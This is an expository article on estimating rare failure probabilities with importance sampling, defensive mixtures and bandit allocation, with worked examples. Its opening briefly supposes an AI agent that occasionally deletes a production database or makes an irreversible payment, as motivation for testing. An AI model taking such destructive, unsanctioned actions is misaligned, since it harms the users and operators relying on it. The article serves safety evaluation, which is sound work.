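# Estimating rare failure probabilities with adaptive importance sampling and bandit allocation

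## Why rare failures are hard to count, and how reweighted sampling helps

Rare-event estimation measures probabilities so small that ordinary observation seldom finds a single case. It is a long-standing problem outside AI, and Owen (2018) lists insurance company failures and electrical blackouts as examples in *Monte Carlo*, a lecture on simulation methods. The same problem now also arises in testing AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools over many steps. An agent may complete almost every task but, once in a very large number of attempts, delete a production database or make an irreversible payment. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) give these examples in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* and argue that safe deployment depends on how often such events happen, because one can rarely show that they cannot happen.

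Some notation is needed. A run is one complete trial of the system, from its starting conditions to its last output or action. Let y stand for everything that happens in a run, and let p(y), the target distribution, be the probability with which deployment would produce it. A judge (a person, a program or another model) decides whether the run counts as a failure; f(y) equals 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The failure probability μ is then the chance that a run under deployment conditions fails:

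μ = Σ p(y) f(y), summed over all possible runs.

### The error of a plain count

Naive Monte Carlo is the obvious way to estimate μ: run the system n times as deployed and take the fraction of runs that fail. This estimate is right on average, but it scatters widely when μ is small. Each run contributes a 1 with probability μ and a 0 otherwise, so a single run has variance μ(1−μ), and the average of n independent runs has variance μ(1−μ)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by μ gives the relative standard error:

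√((1−μ)/(nμ)) ≈ 1/√(nμ)

In n runs, the tester can expect to see nμ failures. Precision therefore depends almost entirely on the number of failures, and a relative error of 10% takes about 100 of them, or 100/μ runs. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that μ may be as low as 10⁻⁹ in safety-critical systems, which would require about 10¹¹ runs.

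| Failure probability μ | Runs for 10% relative error | Failure-free runs needed to put a 95% upper bound at μ | Expected failures at a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁴ | 100 a day |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁶ | 1 a day |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 1 in about three years |

Smaller test budgets leave wide intervals. Suppose 10,000 runs produce ten failures, giving an estimate of 10⁻³. Counts of rare, independent events closely follow the Poisson distribution, and the reference table *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* gives a 95% interval of 4.80 to 18.39 for an observed count of ten. Dividing by 10,000 gives an interval of 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³, with an upper end nearly four times the lower end.

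A test with no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure probability. If that probability is μ, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1−μ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives μ ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Any larger μ would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged their fellow surgeons to use this "rule of three", which they took from the statistician Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series, and they thought it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique based on a single such series.

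The rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate, which is easily mistaken for an estimate. Drug-safety specialists use it to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The rule also assumes independent runs under deployment conditions, so ten thousand runs without a failure on tidy test tasks don't bound the failure rate on messier ones.

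Failure rates this low matter because the expected number of failures is μ times the number of runs, and the number of runs has become very large. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, and OpenAI has since claimed more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If one message in a billion led to a serious failure, there would be two or three a day at the mid-2025 volume, or roughly 900 a year. A message is a smaller unit than an agent's run, so these figures convey only the scale. A developer who sees no failure in 10,000 tests can claim an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ on μ, but even at a much smaller volume of a million runs a day, that bound is compatible with 300 failures a day.

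### Sampling from a different distribution

Importance sampling gets round the shortage of failures by changing what the tester samples. Instead of drawing runs from p, the tester draws N runs from a proposal q, a distribution under which failures are more common, and then corrects for the change by giving each run an importance weight w(y) = p(y)/q(y). A run that the proposal makes a thousand times likelier than deployment would counts for a thousandth as much. The estimate is the weighted average

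μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(yᵢ) f(yᵢ), with each yᵢ drawn from q.

It is unbiased, meaning that it equals μ on average over repeated experiments, because q cancels:

E[w(y) f(y)] = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · f(y)

= Σ p(y) f(y) = μ

The cancellation works only if q(y) is above zero for every failing run that deployment could produce, which is called the support condition. If it fails, the sum leaves out the failing runs that q can never produce, and the estimate settles below μ however many runs the tester adds.

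Suppose a system has one way of failing, with probability 10⁻⁴, and the proposal raises that probability to 0.1. Each failure then carries a weight of 10⁻⁴/0.1 = 10⁻³. A thousand runs yield about 100 failures, whose weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁴. Naive Monte Carlo would need a million runs to produce as many failures.

To compute a weight, the tester must know how likely the run was under both distributions. For a run of many steps, the weight is the product of the probability ratios at each step. Steps whose probabilities the proposal doesn't change cancel out, which lets Corso and colleagues apply the method to simulators whose internal probabilities they can sample from but not write down. At the steps it does change, small differences can compound into a large weight. A ratio of 1.2 at each of 50 steps gives a weight of about 9,000.

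Sometimes the tester knows p/q only up to a constant factor. The usual remedy is self-normalised importance sampling, which cancels the constant by dividing the weighted sum of failures by the sum of all the weights. Owen describes two drawbacks. The proposal must cover everything that p can produce, including harmless runs. Even the best proposal for this estimator also uses half its runs on non-failures, so its relative error cannot fall much below 2/√N, or 10% at 400 runs. That minimum is tiny compared with 10¹¹, but the plain importance sampling estimator has no such minimum.

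The proposal that brings the plain estimator's error down to zero is the target distribution restricted to failures:

p(y | failure) = p(y) f(y)/μ

Every run from the ideal proposal fails, and every weight equals μ exactly, so a single run would give the answer. But calculating these weights requires already knowing μ, because μ is in the denominator of the proposal's formula. Sampling from this distribution by running the system as deployed and keeping only the failures takes about 1/μ runs per failure, which is a large number when failures are rare. Listing all the failures is impractical for a system like a language model. GPT-2 Small, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs, according to Yang and colleagues. The ideal proposal is still a useful target because it shows that a good proposal should raise the probability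 of every failure by the same factor.

### Two sources of error

How far a real proposal falls short of the ideal depends on two quantities. The first is r, the proposal's own failure rate. The second, χ² (chi-squared), measures how unevenly the proposal covers the failures. It is the average, over failing runs from the proposal, of the squared difference between 1 and the ratio p(y | failure)/q(y | failure). Yang and colleagues write the variance of the estimate as

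Var(μ̂) = (μ²/N) · [(1−r)/r + χ²/r]

The formula follows from the weight of a failing run, which is μ/r times the ratio just described. The mean squared weight over all runs from q, counting non-failures as zero, is (μ²/r)(1 + χ²). Subtracting μ², the square of the mean weight, and dividing by N gives the formula.

The first term is the variance caused by runs that end without a failure and so add nothing to the sum. When q = p, there is no unevenness, r equals μ, and the formula reduces to the naive variance μ(1−μ)/N. Raising r from 10⁻⁴ to 0.1 cuts the first term from about 10,000 to 9, so 900 runs are enough for a 10% error if coverage is perfectly even. Raising r further from 0.1 to 0.5 only cuts the term from 9 to 1, so most of the benefit comes while failures are still a small minority of runs.

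The second term comes from uneven coverage, and it has no upper limit. For example, a system might have two failure modes (distinct ways of failing), A and B, each with probability 5 × 10⁻⁵, so that μ is again 10⁻⁴. A proposal that produces A in 9.9% of runs and B in 0.1% has the same failure rate as before, r = 0.1. But B now makes up only 1% of the sampled failures, although it accounts for half of the real risk. χ² is then about 24 and the second term about 243, so a 10% error takes some 25,000 runs instead of 900. If the proposal produces B only once in a million runs, the same error takes about 25 million runs, 25 times as many as with naive Monte Carlo. When B does appear, its very large weight makes the estimate jump upward. One safeguard is a defensive mixture, a proposal that draws a fixed share of its runs from p itself, which caps the weights.

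### Effective sample size, and what it can miss

A tester cannot read χ² off the data directly, so the usual check is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is N if all N weights are equal, and falls towards 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. The formula is a rule of thumb because it treats the weights as fixed numbers unrelated to the outcomes, which, as Owen points out, is not true of importance sampling. It can still reveal some bad proposals. Owen gives the example of a software project with ten tasks of random duration, which takes about 18 days on average, and estimates the probability that it takes more than 70. Ordinary simulation produced two such cases in 10,000. Owen first tried a proposal that made every task four times as long, and got an effective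 sample size of 4.9 out of 10,000, with 43% of the total weight on one observation. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project, and drew 200,000 samples. This raised the effective sample size to about 7,470 and gave an estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of about 1%. The earlier estimate of two in 10,000 was therefore about six times too high. The variance of the new estimate was about 1,200 times lower than ordinary simulation would have given.

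The check uses only the weights of sampled runs, so it cannot detect a failure mode that the proposal has not yet produced. In the earlier example with modes A and B, B appears in 0.1% of runs from the proposal, so about 61% of batches of 500 runs will contain no B. Such a batch has about 50 failures, all of type A and with equal weights, so the effective sample size is 50 out of 50 among the failures and about 450 out of 500 across the whole batch. Yet the estimate is close to 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value, and its calculated standard error of about 13% gives an interval that excludes the true value.

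This happens with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a proposal to the failures (or near-failures) in its latest samples. Owen applies it to two independent, normally distributed variables. The method works when failure means that both exceed 6, because the failures lie in one region. If failure means that either exceeds 6, there are two regions, and the proposal drifts towards one of them, so the estimate is about half the true probability. Yang and colleagues use effective sample size to steer the training of their proposals, but only as coarse feedback. They acknowledge that unseen failure modes can make χ² arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size stays high.

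### Choosing where the next run goes

A tester often has several candidate proposals and little idea beforehand which is best. Deciding how to divide a limited number of runs among them is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines, called arms, with unknown average payoffs, and plays one each turn. Playing the arm that has paid best so far is exploitation, playing a less familiar arm to learn what it pays is exploration, and each turn can go to only one of them. Circuit design involves the same trade-off. *A Review of Bayesian Methods in Electronic Design Automation* (Gao and Boning, 2023) describes algorithms that run the next simulation either where the predicted result is best or where the prediction is least certain. The standard measure of success is regret, which is how much worse the procedure does over all its turns than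 if it had played the best arm throughout. When the arms are proposals or estimators, the aim is low variance instead of a high payoff.

The best arm depends on whether the tester wants to find a failure or to estimate how often failures occur. Red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to make it misbehave, aims to find failures, as does falsification, the search for individual runs in which a control system fails. One confirmed failure proves that μ is above zero and gives developers something to repair, but it does not establish how frequent the failure is. Corso and colleagues observe that falsification methods may converge on a single failure mode, whether the most likely, the most egregious or the first found. A proposal that produced mode A in half of its runs and mode B in none would be excellent for finding failures, but its estimate would settle at 5 × 10⁻⁵, omitting mode B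 however many runs were added. A bandit algorithm that compared arms by their measured variance could well select this proposal over a sounder one, because a mode that never appears adds nothing to the measured variance.

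## A two-stage estimate with a mixture proposal, worked by hand

A tester seldom knows in advance which proposal will cover the failures evenly, but can use some of the runs to find out. In the pilot stage of a two-stage scheme, the tester runs the system under a broad proposal and records where failures occur. The tester then uses these runs to fit a mixture proposal, which combines several distributions in chosen proportions, and draws new runs from it for the estimate. Li, Tan and Chen (2013) worked out the statistical theory of such a scheme in *Two-Stage Importance Sampling With Mixture Proposals*. They recommend sampling every component equally in the pilot unless there is a reason not to, and then choosing the proportions with the lowest variance, as estimated from the pilot data.

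Mixtures suit systems that fail in several ways, because each component can concentrate on one of them. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, gives the example of an electricity company deciding how much oil to store for the winter, when the probability of running out was about 0.003. He first used a proposal that made high demand and low supply more likely in all three winter months at once, and mixed it half and half with the target distribution. This mixture estimated the probability of a shortage about 12 times as efficiently as ordinary simulation. He then replaced the single shifted distribution with seven, one for each combination of months that could cause a shortage, which made the estimate 55 times as efficient as ordinary simulation.

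### Four types of task

To see where such gains come from, suppose an AI agent receives four types of task. The tester knows how common each type is in deployment but not how often the agent fails at it.

| Type | Share of tasks, s | Failure rate, f | Contribution to μ, s × f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.09 | 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| C | 0.009 | 10⁻³ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| D | 0.001 | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

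The contributions add up to μ = 6.8 × 10⁻⁵. Type D tasks account for about 74% of failures, although only one task in a thousand is type D.

The tester can choose the share q of test runs that goes to each type. Everything after the choice of type happens as it would in deployment, so the importance weight is just s/q. A run from the proposal is of a given type with probability q and then fails with probability f, so the mean squared weight, counting non-failures as zero, is

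M = Σ q f (s/q)² = Σ s² f/q, summed over the types.

The variance per run is M − μ². Since μ is fixed, the best shares are the ones that make M smallest. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Σ s√f)² ≤ (Σ s² f/q) × (Σ q) = M,

because the shares q add up to 1. The two sides are equal only when q is proportional to s√f. This is the square-root rule: sample each type in proportion to its share of deployment times the square root of its failure rate. The failure rate enters only through its square root because a type that fails often quickly produces enough failures to measure, and needs fewer runs than its contribution to μ would suggest.

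For B, C and D, s√f equals 9.00 × 10⁻⁴, 2.85 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.24 × 10⁻⁴. Dividing each by their sum, 1.408 × 10⁻³, gives sampling shares of 0.639, 0.202 and 0.159, and A gets no samples. M is the square of that sum, 1.983 × 10⁻⁶, and the variance per run is 1.978 × 10⁻⁶. Naive Monte Carlo has a variance of 6.80 × 10⁻⁵ per run, about 34 times as much.

Testing all four types equally would reduce the variance 18-fold without a pilot. With four types, equal shares make M at most four times its minimum, because (Σ s√f)² is at least as large as Σ s²f. This guarantee weakens as the number of types grows. Owen mentions an electrical grid with about 5,000 ways to fail, for which the factor would be 5,000. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) makes a similar point about mixtures, that equal proportions protect best against the worst case but are too conservative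 when there are many components.

### Fitting the mixture

The square-root rule uses the true failure rates, which the tester doesn't know and must estimate from the pilot. Suppose the pilot consists of 1,000 runs of each type. The tester can put the observed failure rates into the formula for M to predict the variance under any set of shares, including sets the tester hasn't tried. The square-root rule, with observed rates in place of true ones, gives the shares that minimise this predicted variance.

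The rule tolerates fairly large errors in the pilot's rates. If the pilot produces one failure of type B, the observed rate is 10⁻³, ten times too high. If the rates for C and D are accurate, B then receives 85% of the final runs instead of 64%, but the variance is still about 26 times lower than with naive Monte Carlo.

The cross-entropy method instead fits a proposal by choosing, from a given family of distributions, the one closest to the ideal proposal, p(y | failure), in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the ideal probability and the fitted one, taken over runs from the ideal proposal. The ideal probability doesn't depend on the fit, so minimising the divergence amounts to making the observed failures as likely as possible under the fitted proposal, with each failure weighted by p/q to correct for sampling from q rather than p.

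If early batches contain no failures, there is nothing to fit. The method therefore works through easier versions of the problem, as Corso and colleagues describe. It needs a score for each run, such as how close a vehicle came to a collision. In each round:

1. The tester draws a batch from the current proposal and computes the weights.
2. The tester ranks the runs by score and temporarily counts a fixed fraction of the worst as failures, unless at least that many runs have already reached the real failure threshold.
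3. The tester refits the proposal to those runs and uses it for the next batch.

As the proposal shifts towards dangerous situations, the temporary threshold rises until it reaches the real one. A judge who only answers yes or no gives no score to compare with a threshold, so the tester must either find a graded measure of danger or start with a proposal that already produces failures.

In the four-type example, the cross-entropy fit gives each type its share of all failures: 0.132 for B, 0.132 for C and 0.735 for D. Even with perfectly measured failure rates, these shares reduce the variance only tenfold, less than equal shares do. They would be ideal if the proposal could also make individual runs within a type fail more often, but here it can only choose the type. Most of the remaining variance comes from B, which has the lowest failure rate of the three and receives too few runs. When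 a tester can control only the type of test, it is better to minimise the variance directly.

### A share drawn from deployment

A fitted proposal can be badly wrong about situations that the pilot hardly explored. Hesterberg's defensive mixture protects against this by drawing a share α of the runs from the target distribution itself. If g is the fitted proposal, the mixture is

q(y) = α p(y) + (1−α) g(y).

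The second term cannot be negative, so q(y) ≥ α p(y), and every weight w = p/q is at most 1/α. This also limits the mean squared weight of failures. Because f is either 0 or 1, f² = f, and

E[w²f] = Σ q(y) w(y)² f(y)

= Σ p(y) w(y) f(y)

≤ (1/α) Σ p(y) f(y) = μ/α.

The variance per run is therefore at most μ/α − μ², which for rare failures is about 1/α times the naive variance. With α = 0.1, even the worst possible fit gives at most about ten times the variance of naive Monte Carlo. This assumes that the tester chooses between p and g once per run. If a language model mixed them separately at every token, each token would have its own cap of 1/α, and the cap for the whole run would be the product of these.

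This protection reduces efficiency only slightly when the fit is good. Since q(y) is also at least (1−α) g(y), the defensive share multiplies M by at most 1/(1−α), an increase of at most 11% for α = 0.1. Hesterberg generally sets α between 0.1 and 0.5, with higher values for harder problems where he trusts the fitted proposal less. In the example, a 10% defensive component reduces the gain from 34-fold to 31-fold.

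| Sampling shares | A | B | C | D | Variance per run | Reduction | Relative error, 40,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As deployed (naive) | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ | – | 61% |
| Equal | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 18-fold | 14% |
| Cross-entropy fit | 0 | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.735 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10-fold | 19% |
| Square-root rule | 0 | 0.639 | 0.202 | 0.159 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 34-fold | 10% |
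| Square-root rule, 10% defensive | 0.090 | 0.584 | 0.183 | 0.143 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 31-fold | 11% |

The pilot's 4,000 runs are an extra cost. Spending them on naive Monte Carlo would reduce its error only from 61% to 58%.

The estimate has an 11% error but relies on very few type B failures. In 40,000 runs, the defensive design would produce about 296 failures on average: 286 of type D, seven of type C and two or three of type B. Each B failure carries about 22 times the weight of a D failure, and B accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variance. The final stage has a 10% chance of producing no B failures.

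When the fitted proposal is almost perfect, its estimate has a variance close to zero, so even the small variance added by the defensive component can do noticeable harm. In 2000, Owen and Zhou proposed correcting this with control variates, which are quantities whose true averages the tester already knows. Over runs from the mixture, the ratio of any component's probability to the mixture's probability averages exactly 1, so a regression can correct the estimate when the observed average differs from 1. In large samples, the corrected estimate is at least as accurate as one from the best single component alone, given the number of runs that component received in the mixture. For rare failures the improvement is often small. In the oil example, a similar correction by Hesterberg raised the efficiency for the shortage probability only from 55 to 58 times that of ordinary simulation.

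A weight cap also makes it possible to give an upper confidence bound on μ that holds for any number of runs, without assuming that the estimate is normally distributed. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, do this for control systems. They use exploratory simulations to find a region of starting conditions where failures are common, and mix a distribution over that region with the original one. With confidence 1−β, their upper bound is

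μ̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N−1)),

where V is the observed variance of the weighted outcomes and W is the largest possible weight. In a test with a car braking behind another, this bound approached the true failure probability faster than the usual bound from unweighted sampling. It is much less useful for very rare failures. In the four-type example, with 40,000 runs, W = 10 and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 2.2 × 10⁻³, more than 30 times μ. Reducing that term to the size of μ would take about 1.3 million runs, by which point naive Monte Carlo would have produced nearly 90 failures.

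### Weighting by the whole mixture

The cap of 1/α depends on dividing by the run's probability under the whole mixture, whichever component produced the run. This is called the balance heuristic. *Optimally Combining Sampling Techniques for Monte Carlo Rendering* (Veach and Guibas, 1995) introduced it for computer-generated images. To calculate the brightness of a shiny surface, a program can sample either points on the lamp or directions in which the surface reflects light. Sampling the lamp works well for small lamps and rough surfaces, while sampling reflections suits large lamps and polished surfaces. Combining both sets of samples with the balance heuristic works across the whole range.

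If a fraction c of the runs comes from each component, a failing run contributes

p(y) / Σ c q(y), with the sum taken over all the components.

An alternative to the balance heuristic is to divide by the run's probability under only the component that produced it. In the four-type example, a D failure would then have a weight of 1 if it came from the defensive component and 0.0063 if it came from the fitted proposal, whereas the balance heuristic gives it a weight of 0.0070 in either case. Both methods are unbiased when the fitted proposal covers B, C and D, but the few failures with a weight of 1 dominate the alternative's variance and reduce the gain over naive Monte Carlo from 31-fold to about eightfold.

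A theorem in the chapter *Multiple Importance Sampling* shows that no other unbiased combination with non-negative weights can have a variance more than μ²(1/n − 1/N) below the balance heuristic's, where N is the total number of runs and n is the number from the component with the fewest. With 4,000 defensive runs out of 40,000, another combination could reduce the relative error from 10.8% to 10.7% at best. The balance heuristic requires the tester to calculate the probability of every run under every component. This is easy with four task types, but may take a lot of computation when each component is a large model.

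### When the pilot misses a failure mode

Everything so far assumes that the pilot finds all three types that can fail. With 1,000 pilot runs per type, the chance of seeing no B failure is (1−10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. For C it is 37%, and the pilot finds failures of both types only about 6% of the time.

Suppose the first stage measures C and D accurately but finds no B failures. The square-root rule then gives C 56% of the runs, D 44% and B none. Without a defensive component, the estimate settles at 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is 13% too low because it omits B's contribution. The tester would see no sign of this in the results. With 40,000 runs, the calculated relative error is about 4%, less than half that of the correct design, and the 95% interval runs from about 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, which excludes the true value.

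A 10% defensive component gives B 0.9% of the runs, so each B failure has a weight of 0.09/0.009 = 10. The estimate is again unbiased if the tester uses the balance heuristic. (Weighting each run by its own component would leave the average at 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, because the fitted proposal still omits B.) The variance per run is 9.0 × 10⁻⁵, about 1.3 times the naive figure, and nearly all of it comes from B. This is well below the theoretical limit of 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ because the other failures have small weights.

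But in 40,000 runs, the tester can expect only 0.036 failures of type B, so about 96% of repetitions would contain none. The estimate would then be close to 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, with a small calculated error, just as it was without the defensive component. In most of the remaining repetitions, a single B failure would add 10/40,000 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to the estimate, making it more than four times too high. These occasional large overestimates balance the frequent underestimates. The defensive component limits the variance, but a tester with a modest budget will still usually get an underestimate with a small calculated error.

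A larger pilot addresses the cause of the problem, but a 95% chance of at least one B failure requires about 30,000 pilot runs of type B alone. Li and colleagues, however, suggest on theoretical grounds a pilot that grows with the square root of the total number of runs, because pilot runs taken in poor proportions make the final estimate less efficient. For 40,000 total runs, that would mean 200 pilot runs, or 50 per type, which would almost certainly produce no B or C failures. Li and colleagues treat the square root as a minimum and advise a larger pilot when the problem is complex or the proposals cover the target poorly.

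A less demanding precaution is to divide the defensive 10% equally among the types. After a failed pilot, B would then receive 2.5% of the runs, and the variance would be about half the naive figure instead of 1.3 times it. B would still fail only 0.1 times on average in 40,000 runs. After a successful pilot, the gain would be about 33-fold. The equal split looks better only because type A never fails. If it did, each of its failures would carry a weight of up to 36, compared with a cap of 10 when the defensive runs follow the deployment distribution.

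Underestimates of this kind tend to persist. Lu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) point out in *On Exploration, Exploitation and Learning in Adaptive Importance Sampling* that a method that underestimates a category's importance early on will seldom sample it again and may never correct the mistake. They therefore give extra runs to categories about which little is known, an idea borrowed from bandit algorithms, which can keep revising the shares after the pilot.

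### Using the pilot runs again

The 4,000 pilot runs are discarded because keeping them would let the same chance events influence both the choice of proposal and the estimate. In the extreme case Hesterberg describes, the family of proposals is so flexible that the one with the lowest estimated variance puts all its probability on the runs already observed.

Milder versions also cause bias. Suppose the tester gives type B 400 further runs if the pilot found no B failures, and 24,000 if it found at least one. The further runs alone give an unbiased estimate of B's failure rate in either case, but suppose the tester pools them with the pilot runs. After a pilot with no failures, which happens 90% of the time, the expected fraction of pooled runs that fail is 0.04/1,400, or about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. After a pilot with at least one failure, it is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. The average over both cases is 3.9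 × 10⁻⁵, well under half the true rate of 10⁻⁴, because few later runs dilute a low pilot result and many dilute a high one. This would lower the average estimate of μ by about 8%.

Li and colleagues reuse the pilot runs, treating all the runs as if they came from one mixture with the combined proportions. They prove that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the total number of runs, while the random error shrinks only as 1/√n, so the bias is negligible in large samples. Their proof relies on the pilot growing large enough to reveal the right proportions, but the pilot in this example yields only 0.1 B failures on average.

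It is safer to calculate separate estimates from the pilot and the final stage, then average them with weights fixed in advance. Each estimate is unbiased as long as its proposal covers every possible failure, and with fixed weights the average is unbiased too. Weighting the estimates by their observed precision is riskier, and Owen warns against it because the calculated variance tends to be correlated with the estimate. In the example, a pilot that missed B would produce a low estimate and a low calculated variance, so it would receive too much weight.

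Owen and Zhou (2019), in *The square root rule for adaptive importance sampling*, suggest weighting the estimate from round k in proportion to √k. This rule is unrelated to the square-root rule for sampling shares. If the variance of each round's estimate stays constant, falls in proportion to 1/k, or falls at some rate in between, the combined variance is at most 9/8 of the lowest achievable. That assumption suits a long series of similar rounds, but not the four-type example, where the final stage is ten times larger than the pilot and more efficient, and has about a seventeenth of its variance. The √k weights would give the pilot 41% of the total and raise the relative error from 10.8%, using the final stage alone, to about 20%. Weights proportional to the number of runs, one to ten, would reduce the error only to 10.7%, so the tester loses almost no accuracy by discarding the pilot.

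## Letting a bandit algorithm divide the samples between estimators

The two-stage scheme sets the sampling shares once, after the pilot, whereas a bandit algorithm chooses which estimator to use next after every run. Neufeld, György and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Monte Carlo via Bandit Allocation*, show how to do this when a tester has several unbiased estimators of the same quantity and doesn't know which has the lowest variance. In rare-failure testing, one estimator could be naive Monte Carlo and the others importance sampling with different proposals. Each estimator is an arm. To play an arm, the tester draws one run from its proposal and records X = w f, which is the importance weight if the run fails and zero if it doesn't. The final estimate is the plain average of all recorded values.

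This average is unbiased even though early results influence later choices. The next observation has expected value μ whichever arm the algorithm chooses. The tester also fixes the total number of runs in advance, so the average always divides by the same n, unlike the pooled pilot in the two-stage example.

### Excess error as regret

Neufeld and colleagues define regret as n² times the difference between two expected squared errors: that of the average, and that of the best single arm if it had received all n runs. Let V_k be the variance of one observation from arm k, V* the smallest of these variances, and T_k the number of times the algorithm plays arm k. Then

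R_n = Σ E[T_k] (V_k − V*), summed over the arms.

Each run spent on an inferior arm therefore adds that arm's excess variance to the regret. The proof is short:

1. Subtract μ from every observation and let S_k be the sum of the results from arm k. The expected squared error of the average is E[(Σ S_k)²]/n².
2. Expanding the square gives products of sums from different arms. Each turn changes at most one of the two sums in a product, and the expected change is zero whatever happened before. The expected product starts at zero and stays there.
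3. For the squares, a result called Wald's second identity gives E[S_k²] = V_k E[T_k]. It holds for a random T_k as long as the choice of arm never depends on results still to come.
4. The squared error is therefore Σ V_k E[T_k]/n². The best arm alone would have an error of V*/n, which equals Σ V* E[T_k]/n² because the T_k add up to n. Subtracting one from the other and multiplying by n² gives the identity.

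In the four-type example, naive Monte Carlo has a variance of 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ per run, and the mixture with a 10% defensive component has a variance of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. Each naive run adds the difference, about 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, to the regret. Splitting 40,000 runs equally between the two gives a regret of 1.3 and a relative error of 44%, compared with 11% for the mixture alone.

To use an existing bandit algorithm, the tester needs a reward that is highest on average for the arm with the lowest variance. The reward −X² works because V_k = E[X²] − μ² and μ² is the same for every arm. The difference in average reward between two arms equals the difference in their variances, so the usual bandit regret equals the regret defined above, and any guarantee for a bandit algorithm also applies here. Most algorithms expect rewards between 0 and 1. If X lies in that range, the tester can use 1 − X² instead, because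 adding 1 to every reward doesn't change the differences between arms.

### Four algorithms

UCB1 adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average reward:

average reward + √(2 ln t / T_k),

where t is the current turn. After playing every arm once, it plays whichever arm has the highest total, updates that arm's average and repeats. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", because an arm's true average is unlikely to exceed this total. The bonus of a neglected arm slowly grows, since t increases while T_k does not, so the algorithm eventually returns to it.

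UCB-V replaces the bonus with one based on v, the measured variance of the arm's rewards:

√(2vE/T_k) + 3cE/T_k,

where c is a positive constant and E grows in proportion to ln t. If an arm's rewards hardly vary, the first term is small and the algorithm needs fewer plays to rule the arm out. This isn't always an improvement. In simulations in *UCB-min* (2026), a variance-aware algorithm ended with about a tenth of UCB1's regret when the arms had standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3. With standard deviations of 2 to 4, its bonus was too large and its regret grew almost linearly. Taking the smaller of the two bonuses for each arm gave the lowest regret when half the arms had high variance and half low.

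KL-UCB uses the highest average reward m that is still plausible given the arm's results, which means the largest m satisfying

KL(average reward, m) ≤ (ln t + 3 ln ln t)/T_k.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips with those probabilities of success. When the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, a small difference between them produces a relatively large divergence, so the algorithm can tell such arms apart much sooner than UCB1 can.

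Thompson sampling chooses at random. It keeps a probability distribution for each arm's average reward, which is uniform at first and narrows as results come in. On each turn, the algorithm:

1. draws one value from each arm's distribution;
2. plays the arm with the highest draw;
3. converts the reward into a 1 or a 0 by a weighted coin flip, so that a reward of 0.8 becomes a 1 with probability 0.8;
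4. updates that arm's distribution with the result.

An arm with few results has a wide distribution and sometimes produces the highest draw, which gives it further runs.

The regret of each of these algorithms grows no faster than ln n, where n is the number of runs. The excess squared error is the regret divided by n², while the best arm's squared error falls only as 1/n, so when n is large, not knowing the best arm at the start increases the error by only a tiny fraction.

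### When runs differ in cost

Some estimators take longer per run than others. If a run of arm k takes δ_k on average, a total time t yields about t/δ_k observations and a squared error of about δ_k V_k/t. The best arm therefore has the lowest product of average run time and variance. In the four-type example, naive Monte Carlo has 31 times the variance of the mixture, so the mixture is preferable unless each of its runs takes more than 31 times as long.

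The reward −X² relied on μ² being the same for every arm. Once cost multiplies the variance, the arms differ by δ_k μ², which the tester doesn't know. Neufeld and colleagues solve this by playing the chosen arm twice. If the observations are X₁ and X₂ and the costs are D₁ and D₂, the reward is

−¼ (D₁ + D₂)(X₁ − X₂)².

Subtracting one observation from the other cancels μ, and the average of (X₁ − X₂)² is 2V_k. The average of D₁ + D₂ is 2δ_k. If the D values are independent of the X values, the average reward is −¼ × 2δ_k × 2V_k = −δ_k V_k, as required.

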